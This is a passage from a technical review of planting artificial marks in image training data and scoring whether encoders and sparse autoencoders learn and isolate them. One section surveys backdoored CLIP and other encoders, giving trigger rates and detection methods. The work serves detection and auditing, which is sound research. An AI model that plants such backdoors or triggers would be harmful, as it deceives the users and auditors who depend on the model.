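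With only two classes, a missing mark can matter more, because its absence is evidence for the other class. Bacha and George also put a red square on training images of sheep and fine-tuned a pretrained network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network often classified test sheep without the square as cows.

On the CIFAR-10 networks, Bacha and George also tested a method that traces a prediction back to regions of the training images. For ships with the square, they took the ten training images that contributed most to the wrong prediction and measured what proportion of the most influential pixels lay inside the square. Both this proportion and the networks' errors increased with the injection rate. Because they report both at every rate, a reader can tell whether a low proportion reflects a weak method or a network that had barely learned the square.

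### Training without labels: the mark must identify the image

A mark lowers SimCLR's loss only if it helps the encoder pick out an image's matching view from the rest of the batch, so the most helpful mark is one that differs for every image.

In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave every CIFAR-10 image its own random patch, 10 pixels wide, in the top left corner. The SimCLR loss quickly dropped close to zero, but it fell much more slowly without the patches. Once the encoder can match two views of an image by their patch, learning other features can do little to lower the loss further.

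On larger collections, the team used patches covering a ninth of each image, then trained a linear classifier on the finished encoder. Accuracy fell from about 70% without patches to 10% with them on STL-10, which has ten classes, and from about 15% to 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The accuracies with patches are what random guessing would give. A decoder trained to reconstruct images from SimCLR's embeddings recovered little besides the patch.

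The result depends on the training objective. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, reached 56% on STL-10 with the patches, slightly more than without them. Filling in a corner patch does not reduce its errors elsewhere in the image. Wang and colleagues' own method, which trains on pairs of views with a different loss, also kept its accuracy. It learned the patch along with the rest of the picture, and its reconstructions showed both.

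These experiments used small encoders and altered the images mildly, with horizontal flips and crops that kept at least 80% of the image's area. A corner patch usually remains visible after both. The original SimCLR recipe also changes colours strongly, which would make a coloured patch less reliable for matching views, so the collapse might be less complete with that recipe.

#### A watermark shared by many images

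Most planted artifacts are not unique to an image. An experimenter typically stamps one watermark on many images, and that helps SimCLR far less. The loss formula gives an estimate. Take a batch of 250 images, or 500 views, and an encoder that responds to nothing except the mark. Assume that the mark survives in both views and that *τ* is small. An encoder that cannot tell any views apart has a loss of ln 499, about 6.2. Unique marks can reduce this almost to zero. A shared mark only divides the batch into marked and unmarked views, and the encoder still has to guess within each group. If a share *q* of the images carries the mark, the loss falls by approximately

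$$-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

| Share of images with the same mark | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| Every image has a different mark | about 6.2 |

The reduction is largest when 50% of images are marked and declines above that, because a mark on every image cannot distinguish one image from another. The formula depends only on prevalence, not on injection rate or phi, because SimCLR has no target class. Concentrating a fixed number of marked images in one class would strengthen the mark's correlation with that class's label without changing the estimated reduction.

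This arithmetic estimates how much learning the mark would lower the training loss, and even a small reduction may be enough for the encoder to learn it. Wang and colleagues did not test a shared mark, so their results cannot show how many copies of one watermark a SimCLR encoder needs. An experimenter who plants a shared mark should compare the encoder's response to it with a control encoder's, and should not treat the collapse with unique patches as evidence that the encoder learned the mark.

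### Training on captions: the mark must go with words

A mark helps CLIP match images with captions only if the captions of marked images differ from other captions, but those captions need not describe the mark. A symbol that appears mostly on X-rays of enlarged hearts can help CLIP match those X-rays with reports that mention enlarged hearts, even if no report mentions the symbol.

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, tested this on chest X-rays with written radiology reports. They assigned a symbol to each of five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. During training, they marked each image with probability 0.9. With probability 0.9, a marked image received the symbols for all the findings it had; otherwise, it received the symbols for all the findings it lacked. Each symbol therefore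 appeared on 81% of the images with its finding (0.9 × 0.9) and on 9% of those without it (0.9 × 0.1).

They trained one network on the labels and another on images and reports, as in CLIP. For each, they also trained a control model on unmarked images. They tested all four models on 234 X-rays from another collection, with no symbols, with each symbol on the images that had its finding (helpful), and with each symbol on the images that lacked that finding (misleading). They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

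| Model | No symbols | Helpful symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, control | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Labels, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Images and reports, control | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| Images and reports, trained with symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |

The symbols hardly affected the control models, so they did not hide much that mattered for the diagnosis. By this check, both the supervised network and the network trained on reports clearly learned the symbols. The supervised network followed them almost completely. The network trained on reports relied on them somewhat less, but at an AUC of 0.165, misleading symbols still usually reversed its ranking.

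Palepu and Beam expected that matching images with text might lead a model to ignore visual features with no counterpart in the text. Their symbols have a counterpart, because each one goes with a finding that the reports discuss. A hospital logo unrelated to the content of the reports would test that idea better.

They then fine-tuned the networks on unmarked images, using 1% of another collection's training set. With misleading symbols, the supervised network still scored only 0.012, while the network first trained on reports rose to 0.648. Palepu and Beam conclude that image-text training makes a shortcut easier to remove by fine-tuning. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the supervised network kept the output layer trained on the symbols, whereas the other network received a new one trained only on unmarked images. Part of the difference may therefore come from the output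 layers rather than the encoders. A discovery test is worth repeating after fine-tuning, since a mark that strongly affected the original model may affect the fine-tuned model much less.

The study used the same probabilities in all its marked training, so it shows that these probabilities were sufficient but not how far an experimenter could lower them.

### What backdoored encoders add

Marking rates from backdoor research on CLIP need careful reading, because the encoder may not have been trained. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) marked 10% of the fine-tuning images to plant backdoors in adapted CLIP models. Depending on the dataset, the models assigned an average of 79–98% of triggered images from the trained classes to the chosen class. But CLIP's image and text encoders stayed frozen, and training changed only a small added network that adjusts the text prompt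 for each image. The embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlapped, while the added network's outputs for triggered images formed a tight cluster. A search of the image encoder should therefore find no trace of learning, and 10% is not a rate at which CLIP's encoder learns a mark.

To detect such backdoors, Jindal and colleagues look for a faint change across the whole image that pushes unrelated images into one class with unusual ease. They correctly classified 47 of 50 models as clean or backdoored. Their method separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 and 0.687 for two older methods that they adapted. The older methods favour marks that change only a few pixels, but the marks in these models were often faint and spread over the image.

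Feng and colleagues searched encoders directly for the smallest mark that makes the embeddings of different images nearly identical, and flagged an encoder if that mark was small enough. They tested the method on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, with three sources for the backdoor's target. Accuracy was between 97.7% and 99.1% for each source. On CLIP encoders it was 100% in five of six settings and 87.5% in the other, where the method missed 3 of 12 backdoored encoders. The target in that setting was a set of differently worded captions, which Feng and colleagues think made the embeddings of marked images less tightly clustered.

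Before running the search, they also checked that each backdoored encoder had learned its mark. When the target was an image, they included an encoder only if the trigger succeeded at least 99% of the time in a classifier built on that encoder. When the target was text, they required a minimum score for the strength of the backdoor. This selection ensures that any mark the search misses is one the encoder had learned. But it also excludes weakly learned marks, which are probably the hardest to find, so the high accuracy applies only to strong backdoors.

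The same problem can arise for individual images. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers an image patch by patch and tracks its embedding. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding barely changes at first, because the trigger dominates it, and then jumps once the masking disables the trigger. The embeddings therefore form two or more clusters, while those of a clean image usually change gradually and form one. Across five backdoored models, the method flagged 83–97% of triggered images and 17–28% of clean ones. Only 5% of the test images contained a trigger, so most of the flagged images were clean.

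The lowest detection rate, 83%, came from an encoder on which the trigger did not always work. The trigger worked on 90% of the images that the method caught but on only 49% of those it missed. Among the images on which the trigger worked, the detection rate was about 90%.

Methods that detect backdoors well may not find an ordinary watermark. A backdoor trigger can make an encoder give unrelated images almost identical embeddings, with a similarity of 0.99 in Feng and colleagues' example. A watermark that is only correlated with a class usually leaves most of the image's content in the embedding. Kauffmann and colleagues' logos, for instance, lowered CLIP's accuracy on trucks by less than five percentage points. A method that looks for nearly identical embeddings could therefore miss such a watermark even when the encoder has learned it.

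The shares of marked images below are calculated from different totals because the training methods use different information. A "yes" means that the share was enough for the encoder to learn the mark under that study's training settings and by that study's measure.

| Study | Encoder or classifier | Marked share in training | Did it learn the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations*: strongest noise | Classifiers trained on labels | 1–3 of 50,000–60,000 images | Yes; accuracy on marked images fell further at about 10–100 images |
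| *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations*: natural contexts | Pretrained classifier, fine-tuned on labels | 10 images of one class | In five of nine trials |
| Bacha and George | Small classifier trained on labels | 0–100% of dogs | Increasingly; marked ships failed long before unmarked dogs |
| Wang and colleagues | SimCLR | 100%, a different patch on each image | Yes, and lost the content |
| Palepu and Beam | Classifier trained on labels | Each symbol on 81% of images with its finding and 9% without | Yes, almost completely |
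| Palepu and Beam | Encoder trained on images and reports | The same | Yes, somewhat less strongly |
| Feng and colleagues | Backdoored encoders, including CLIP | Selected by strength of effect, not by rate | Yes, by selection |
| Jindal and colleagues | CLIP with frozen encoders and a small added network | 10% of fine-tuning images | The added network did; the image encoder did not change |

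## How recovery of a planted artifact is scored

Once an experimenter has shown that an encoder learned a mark, they can score a search for the mark in that encoder. Some scores compare a latent's activity with a list of which test images carry the mark. Others compare the latent's direction with the mark's direction, or record how high the latent ranks in a list of suspect latents. The same latent can score well on some of these measures and badly on others.

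### Does the latent respond to the mark?

Let *a<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) be the activation of latent *j* on image *x*. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray experiments. For a latent, it compares a random marked image *x*<sup>+</sup> with a random unmarked image *x*<sup>−</sup>, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}_j = P\big(a_j(x^+) > a_j(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(a_j(x^+) = a_j(x^-)\big)$$

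Precision, recall and F1 need a threshold above which the latent counts as active. For an SAE latent this is usually zero. If TP is the number of marked images on which the latent is active, FP the number of unmarked images on which it is active, and FN the number of marked images on which it is silent, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

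Recall here counts images. The recall of a whole search counts artifacts.

In this example, a latent that fires on 90% of marked images and 2% of unmarked ones is tested on 100,000 images. The last column gives the F1 of a useless latent that fires on every image.

| Prevalence in the test images | True hits | False hits | Precision | F1 | F1 if always active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 0.08 | 0.002 |
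| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The latent is the same in every row. An F1 of 0.46 at 1% prevalence is therefore a better result than an F1 of 0.67 at 50%, which a latent can reach without distinguishing any images at all. Two studies with different prevalences can't compare their F1 scores directly, but they can if both publish the two firing rates. With *t* for the rate on marked images, *u* for the rate on unmarked images and *q* for the prevalence, anyone can compute

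$$\text{precision} = \frac{tq}{tq+u(1-q)}$$

The AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on prevalence. If the example latent is either on or off, its AUROC is 0.94 in every row. But when the mark is rare, a latent can have a high AUROC even if many of its hits are wrong. Suppose 1% of images carry a timestamp, another 1% contain some other printed text, and a latent fires on all text. Half of its hits are wrong, yet its AUROC is 0.995, because the other text makes up only about 1% of the images without a timestamp.

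*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures for this kind of insensitivity. The tests used neurons and other units from vision and language models, each paired with labels for a concept that fits it well. They randomly removed half of the positive labels, or randomly added enough to double their number, and checked whether the score fell noticeably. Removing labels imitates a unit that is too broad for the concept, like the text latent, and adding them imitates one that is too narrow.

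| Measure | Units whose score fell when half the labels were removed | Units whose score fell when the labels were doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 99% | 0% |
| Recall alone | 46% | 100% |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. (The paper treats the unit's activity as the thing to predict, so its "precision" and "recall" are swapped relative to the table, and its "inverse AUC" is the AUROC defined above.) Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. They also tested which measures rank the correct concept above the wrong ones for neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. Correlation did best and F1 somewhat worse, probably because no single threshold suits every neuron.

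A latent that responds to the class rather than the mark can also have a high F1. If two classes are the same size and the mark is on 80% of the images in the first and 20% in the second, a latent that fires on every image in the first class and none in the second has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.8 for the mark. Scoring the latent within each class removes this effect, as does testing it on the same images with and without the mark.

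Many encoders produce one activation vector per image patch, so the experimenter must decide when the latent counts as active on the whole image. If one active patch is enough, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per patch makes the latent fire on about 18% of unmarked images with 196 patches, assuming that errors are independent across patches. Averaging over patches avoids this problem but dilutes the response to a mark that covers only two or three of them.

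### Does the latent point in the right direction?

The mark's true direction comes from paired images. Let *z*(*x*) be the encoder's activation vector for image *x*, and *x*′ the same image with the mark. Averaging over *n* pairs gives

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z(x_i')-z(x_i)\big), \qquad \cos(w_j,v)=\frac{w_j\cdot v}{\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the latent's column in the SAE's decoder. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide. Studies often count 0.8 as a match, which still allows an angle of 37 degrees. Chance alone gives much lower values: in a space with 768 dimensions, the closest of 30,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.15.

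A detector can identify the mark well even if its weights don't align closely with the mark's direction. Suppose the mark raises the activity of one neuron and leaves a second unchanged, and the random fluctuations of the two neurons have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear detector subtracts 0.8 times the second neuron's activity from the first's. This cancels much of the noise, but the detector's weights then have a cosine of only 0.78 with the mark's direction. An SAE latent can likewise detect the mark well but have a poor direction, because the encoder determines when it fires and the decoder determines its direction. F1 and AUROC measure how well the latent's firing detects the mark, and the cosine measures how closely its direction matches the mark's.

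The direction matters most when someone uses it to correct a model. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned their melanoma classifiers to stop responding along an estimated timestamp direction. In one of them, a ResNet-18, accuracy on stamped images rose from 54% to 59% when they estimated the direction with a linear classifier, and to 73% when they used the difference between group averages. The second correction also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%.

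They also computed the cosine between the estimate and each pair's difference separately, then averaged the cosines. This method has a lower maximum score. If every pair's difference has a cosine of 0.5 with the average direction, even a perfect estimate of that average scores 0.5. A low score may therefore mean that the mark moves different images in different directions, which no single latent could match.

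The measured direction can be wrong because an opaque mark also hides content. Averaging over many pairs, as Bareeva and colleagues did, helps when the mark covers something different in each image, but not when it always covers the same thing, such as a bird's beak. Adding a plain patch of the same size and position to the comparison images would correct for content that is always hidden.

### Choosing the best of thousands

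An experimenter who knows where the mark is will usually score every latent and report the best one. With thousands of latents, some will score well by luck. Suppose 30,000 latents have nothing to do with the mark, and the experimenter ranks them by AUROC on 20 marked and 20 unmarked images. If the latents vary independently, the best will typically reach about 0.86. With 1,000 images of each kind, it will reach only about 0.55.

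The remedy is to choose the latent on one set of images and score it on another. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend using one set of data to write a neuron's description and another to evaluate it. Any threshold also has to come from the first set. With paired images, both versions of a photograph belong in the same set, since otherwise the latent could be scored on versions of photographs that were used to choose it.

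A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a latent whose direction overlaps with the mark's by chance. Testing on new images doesn't correct for this, because such a latent will respond to the mark there too. Korznikov and colleagues measured this effect on a language model. They trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random values, then looked for the single latent that best predicted a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. In one setting, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, the best latent reached 0.70 in an SAE with frozen random decoder directions, the same as in a fully trained SAE. With a frozen random encoder, it reached 0.65.

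An AUROC of 0.8 for the best latent is weak evidence that an SAE isolated a watermark. Training a partly random SAE of the same size on the same encoder shows how much of that score an SAE can reach without learning the watermark's direction.

### Searching without the answer

Choosing the best latent with the help of the mark's labels tests isolation only. To test flagging, the method has to rank the latents without those labels, for instance by how much each contributes to a class score, as Dreyer and colleagues did. The experimenter then looks up the rank *r* of the latent that responds to the mark and records whether it falls within the first *k* places:

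$$\text{hit@}k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r\le k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The value of *k* should reflect how many latents a person would inspect. A latent ranked 300th of 30,000 is in the top 1%, but an auditor who looks at only the top 50 will miss it. A random ranking would have a 0.17% chance of putting it in the top 50, so even a modest hit rate over many planted marks can be far better than chance.

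| What the experimenter does | What it tests | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the mark's labels to choose a latent, then scores it on new images | Isolation | F1, AUROC or cosine of that latent |
| Ranks all latents without the labels, then uses the labels to find the mark's latent in the list | Flagging | Rank, or hit@*k* |

The labels can indirectly affect a supposedly blind ranking. An experimenter who tries five ranking formulas and reports the one that puts the watermark highest has used the labels to choose the formula. Choosing the formula on a separate group of models with other planted marks avoids this, but an auditor with one unfamiliar encoder has no such group.

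### Several planted faults at once

A model may have learned several spurious features, and a search that finds the most obvious one can miss the rest. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built SpotCheck, an early test for this situation. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to say whether a square was present. To plant a fault, they mislabelled all training pictures with a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle. Each network had one to three faults, and the team verified that it had learned them.

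The search methods in this test return groups of images on which they suspect that the network fails. Let *G<sub>m</sub>* be the images affected by planted fault *m*, and *Ĝ<sub>k</sub>* a reported group. A reported group belongs to a fault if at least 80% of its images do:

$$\frac{|\hat G_k\cap G_m|}{|\hat G_k|}\ge 0.8$$

A fault counts as found if the groups that belong to it together cover at least 80% of its images. Over all faults and all reported groups,

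$$\text{discovery rate}=\frac{\text{planted faults found}}{\text{planted faults}},\qquad \text{false discovery rate}=\frac{\text{reported groups that belong to no fault}}{\text{reported groups}}$$

Suppose a network has three faults and a method reports four groups of images. The first two groups lie inside the first fault and together cover 90% of it. The third group contains equal parts of the second and third faults, and the fourth is a random assortment. The discovery rate is 1/3 and the false discovery rate is 1/2. The mixed group counts as false even though every image in it belongs to a real fault. Merging several faults into one group explained a significant portion of the failures that Plumb and colleagues observed.

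| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic pictures | False discovery rate, synthetic pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot (the team's own) | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The synthetic results are averages over 100 networks. The false discovery rates leave out every network in which the method found no fault, which probably favors Barlow most. For all four methods, the discovery rate fell as the number of faults rose from one to three.

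The photographs came from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects. Discovery rates were much lower on these photographs, even though the team relaxed both thresholds to 50%. The team could not calculate a false discovery rate, because a network trained on photographs may also have natural faults, so a group that matches no planted fault could be a real discovery.

A later method, from *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023), groups test images by which training images influenced the network's predictions. On a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, its reported discovery rate was 0.91, against 0.85 for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was also higher, at 0.15 against 0.07. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues planted a tag, a stripe or a blur in all training X-rays of one age group. About 80% of the training images that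 the method identified as causing the resulting errors carried the planted signal. But every training image of that age group carried it, so the score doesn't show whether the method found the signal or only the age group.

SpotCheck's rules also work for SAE latents if the images that activate a latent count as a reported group. They are useful when an SAE splits a mark across several latents. If three latents each respond to a different 30% of the marked images with 95% precision, the best of them has an F1 of only 0.46. Together they cover 90% of the marked images, so the mark counts as found. However, whether a latent passes the 80% precision rule depends on prevalence. The latent in the worked example above would pass at 10% prevalence and fail at 1%.

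### Tests in which every true direction is known

Planting a mark in photographs gives researchers one known true direction among thousands of unknown ones. If they instead generate artificial activation vectors, without images or an encoder, they can check every latent against a full list of the true directions.

The 3,200 known directions that Korznikov and colleagues used lie in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation vector combines about 20 of them. For each true direction *f<sub>i</sub>*, they took the best cosine over all latents, and they compared this with the share of variance that the SAE explained:

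$$\text{recovery}(f_i)=\max_j \cos(f_i,w_j),\qquad \text{explained variance}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

The team also tested the SAEs on easier data, in which all directions were equally common instead of mostly rare. Three of the four SAE designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activation vectors while recovering almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The top-*k* design recovered 99.9% of them. It allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The team suggests that the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions that reconstruct the data equally well.

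These directions are very crowded. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.15. Some features tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, too few for every feature to have its own.

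Their score for directions pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine, and averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}}|\cos(f_i,w_j)|$$

*L* is the number of latents and *N* is the number of features. One-to-one pairing prevents one latent from counting as a match for several similar features. The benchmark also calculates each latent's F1 for the feature it matches best.

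No SAE design did well on every measure. Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the data from small parts of their dictionary as well as from the whole, had the best F1, about 0.88, but explained relatively little variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one at a time, explained the most variance but had poor F1 and MCC. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark, top-*k* again matched the true directions best.

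Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore encoded these features clearly, but the SAEs isolated them less well. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.9999, which again shows that AUROC barely distinguishes between good detectors of rare features. The SAEs' F1 of 0.88 is an average over latents, so a feature that no latent matches does not lower it, and the score does not mean that the SAEs found 88% of the features. A planted-artifact test checks whether any latent matches a given feature, which is a harder requirement.

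Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision. Making the features vary more in strength improved the match between directions but lowered F1, because weak occurrences are hard to tell from noise. A watermark printed at varying opacity might have the same effect.

#### Do the usual SAE scores track true quality?

On real networks, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked three of these scores on SynthSAEBench, using 35 trained SAEs and an artificial "oracle" SAE with 4,096 correct directions and correct activations. A working score should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 and put the oracle at or near the top.

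Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents to predict a concept, mostly passed. For single features that the SAEs had enough capacity to learn, its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on the number of latents. But with 16 latents it can hardly separate a mediocre SAE from a good one, because its accuracy exceeded 99% for almost every SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

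To compute Spurious Correlation Removal, which seems the most relevant score for planted artifacts, researchers train a classifier on data in which a target concept and a spurious one always occur together, switch off the latents most associated with the spurious concept, and measure how much of the bias disappears. With 10 latents switched off, the score's rank correlation with MCC was 0.65, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored above the oracle. With 500 switched off, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether switching off latents for one class leaves the other classes alone, had a correlation with MCC of about zero at its standard setting.

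Chanin also scored one language-model SAE five times with different random seeds. The Spurious Correlation Removal score with 500 latents averaged 0.35, and a difference of less than about 0.09 between two single runs could be due to the seed alone. A study that uses this score to show that an SAE has separated a watermark from a class therefore needs repeated runs and a direct check, such as the cosine similarity with the watermark's measured direction.

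#### What synthetic activations leave out

In all these tests, each feature is a fixed direction that the experimenters add to the activation vector. A real encoder may not represent a watermark this way. Its response may change direction with the mark's position or the image underneath, leaving no single true direction for a latent to match. Synthetic activations also have no pixels, so the tests can't cover cases where a mark hides an object, is partly cropped out or resembles natural text. No encoder is trained, so every feature is present from the start, whereas a real encoder may never learn the mark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows how many features a real network has or how often they occur together, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses.

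They regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement because an SAE design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is very unlikely to work on a real network. That is reasonable for a whole dictionary, but one planted mark may be much easier to recover than the average feature. SAEs recover common directions best, and an experimenter can make a watermark as common and as strong as necessary. Success on synthetic data also doesn't reliably carry over to real networks. The top-*k* design recovered nearly all of the equally common directions, but Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random versions of it scored almost as well as the trained one on a language model.

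## What sparse dictionaries recover

Because an SAE is trained to use few active latents, it can merge a planted mark with its class. If a mark nearly always appears with one class, the SAE can represent the marked class with one active latent instead of two, one for the class and one for the mark.

### Why a dictionary can merge the mark with the class

Suppose every unmarked image of a class produces the activation vector **c**, and a mark adds the vector **a**. The mark appears on a fraction *r* of the images in this class and on no others. The class then has only two activation vectors, **c** and **c** + **a**, and two different dictionaries reconstruct both exactly.

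| Dictionary | Active latents, unmarked image | Active latents, marked image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: **c** and **a** | 1 | 2 | 1 + *r* |
| Blended: **c** and **c** + **a** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an injection rate of 40%, the separate dictionary needs 1.4 active latents per class image and the blended one needs 1.0. If sparsity means few active latents, the blended dictionary is sparser at any injection rate above zero.

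Many SAEs penalise the total strength of the latents instead of their number. Let **c** have length 1, let **a** have length *m* and be perpendicular to **c**, and give every dictionary column length 1. The average penalties are then proportional to

$$\text{separate: } 1+rm, \qquad \text{blended: } 1-r+r\sqrt{1+m^2}$$

With *r* = 0.4 and *m* = 1, the penalty is 1.40 for separate latents and 1.17 for the blend, so the blend still has the lower penalty, but by a smaller margin. A top-*k* SAE has no such penalty, but blending frees one of its *k* active latents for another feature.

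At *r* = 1, every class image contains the mark and has the activation **c** + **a**. No method that uses only these activations can identify which part comes from the mark.

On images marked as in training, a blended latent has perfect F1 and AUROC because it is active on every marked image and inactive on all others. But its cosine with the mark's true direction is *m*/√(1 + *m*²), which is 0.71 for *m* = 1 and 0.45 for *m* = 0.5. It reaches the usual cut-off of 0.8 only if the mark is at least a third stronger than the class. Switching this latent off would also remove the evidence for the class on every marked image. An experimenter who measures only when the latent fires would miss both problems.

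Researchers who study language models call a similar effect feature absorption. As *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a latent that seems to stand for a general feature stays silent on some inputs where it should fire, because a latent for a more specific feature has taken over its role. In the calculation above, the class is the general feature and the mark is the specific one, since the mark never occurs without the class. The class latent should therefore stay silent on marked images. An experimenter could look for these missing activations in a real SAE, even before finding the latent that fires instead.

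Marking images in other classes can force the dictionary to learn a latent for **a** alone. A marked image from another class has the activation **d** + **a**. The latents **c**, **d** and **c** + **a** cannot reconstruct it, because that would require subtracting **c** and SAE activations cannot be negative. The dictionary therefore needs either **a** alone or another blend, **d** + **a**. If the mark appears in ten classes, separate latents take up 11 entries and blends take up 20, so a dictionary without room for a blend in every class has to learn **a** alone. Even then, that latent may stay inactive in the original class, where **c** + **a** reconstructs the activation with one latent instead of two.

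Matryoshka SAEs should blend **c** and **a** less. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes how these SAEs must also reconstruct each activation from only the first few latents of the dictionary, at several cut-offs. When a cut-off includes the latent for **c** but not the next latent, the best reconstruction of a marked image uses **c**. The class latent therefore learns to fire on marked images too, and the next latent only has to add **a**.

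All of this assumes that a class is one fixed vector. Real classes vary and share parts with other classes, which makes blending less favorable.

### A watermark on every six

The watermarked digits in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* are an example of *r* = 1, because every training image of a six carries the mark. The team trained five small classifiers on each of three versions of the data, with a stripe, a dotted line or a signature. The classifiers therefore did train on the planted artifact, but the dictionary describes the images' pixels and not the classifiers' activations. The team learned its 400 patterns **d**<sub>*j*</sub> from the marked images and wrote each image **x** as a sparse sum of them:

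$$\min_{\alpha}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \mathbf{x}-\sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{d}_j\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|\alpha_j|$$

The two terms have the same roles as in an SAE, but the team solves for the strengths *α<sub>j</sub>* separately for each image instead of training an encoder to predict them. The team chose which patterns to remove based on their overlap with the watermark's known location, so the experiment tests only isolation.

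Removing the patterns would also damage the sixes if the patterns mixed the watermark with parts of the digit, but the damage was small. The team removed the best number of patterns, retrained the classifiers, and tested them on images with randomly distributed watermarks. Accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of a classifier trained on clean data for the stripe, came within 0.2 points for the signature, and showed no difference for the dotted line. Fixed dictionaries of waves or wavelets did much worse, and removing their components did not improve the classifiers for the stripe or the dotted line.

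The accuracies may be slightly too high. The main text describes new models trained from scratch, while the supplement describes fine-tuning the old ones on cleaned test images. If the final test set contained the same digits, every method would have benefited. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than the accuracies.

The success at *r* = 1 is consistent with the derivation because a handwritten six is not a fixed vector. Its strokes vary from image to image, and similar strokes occur in other digits, whereas each signature looks the same and sits in the same corner. A dictionary can therefore cover the signature alone with a handful of patterns, but would need many more to cover all combinations of six and signature. In a deep layer of a classifier, images of one class tend to become more alike, which would remove much of the advantage of representing the signature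 separately.

### A watermark that the network had already learned

An older test used a network that had learned a natural artifact. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, uses it to recognise cartons. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, from 2022, divides the activation space of one layer into four perpendicular subspaces. This is not a sparse dictionary, but it has the same purpose of separating the features that a network combines. The contribution of subspace *k* to the output is

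$$R_k=(U_k^{\top}\mathbf{h})^{\top}(U_k^{\top}\mathbf{g})$$

where **h** contains the activations, **g** describes how strongly the output responds to each neuron, and *U<sub>k</sub>* projects onto the subspace. The method looks for subspaces with large, distinct contributions. It can therefore ignore a feature that varies a lot but has no effect on the output, whereas an SAE has to reconstruct such a feature.

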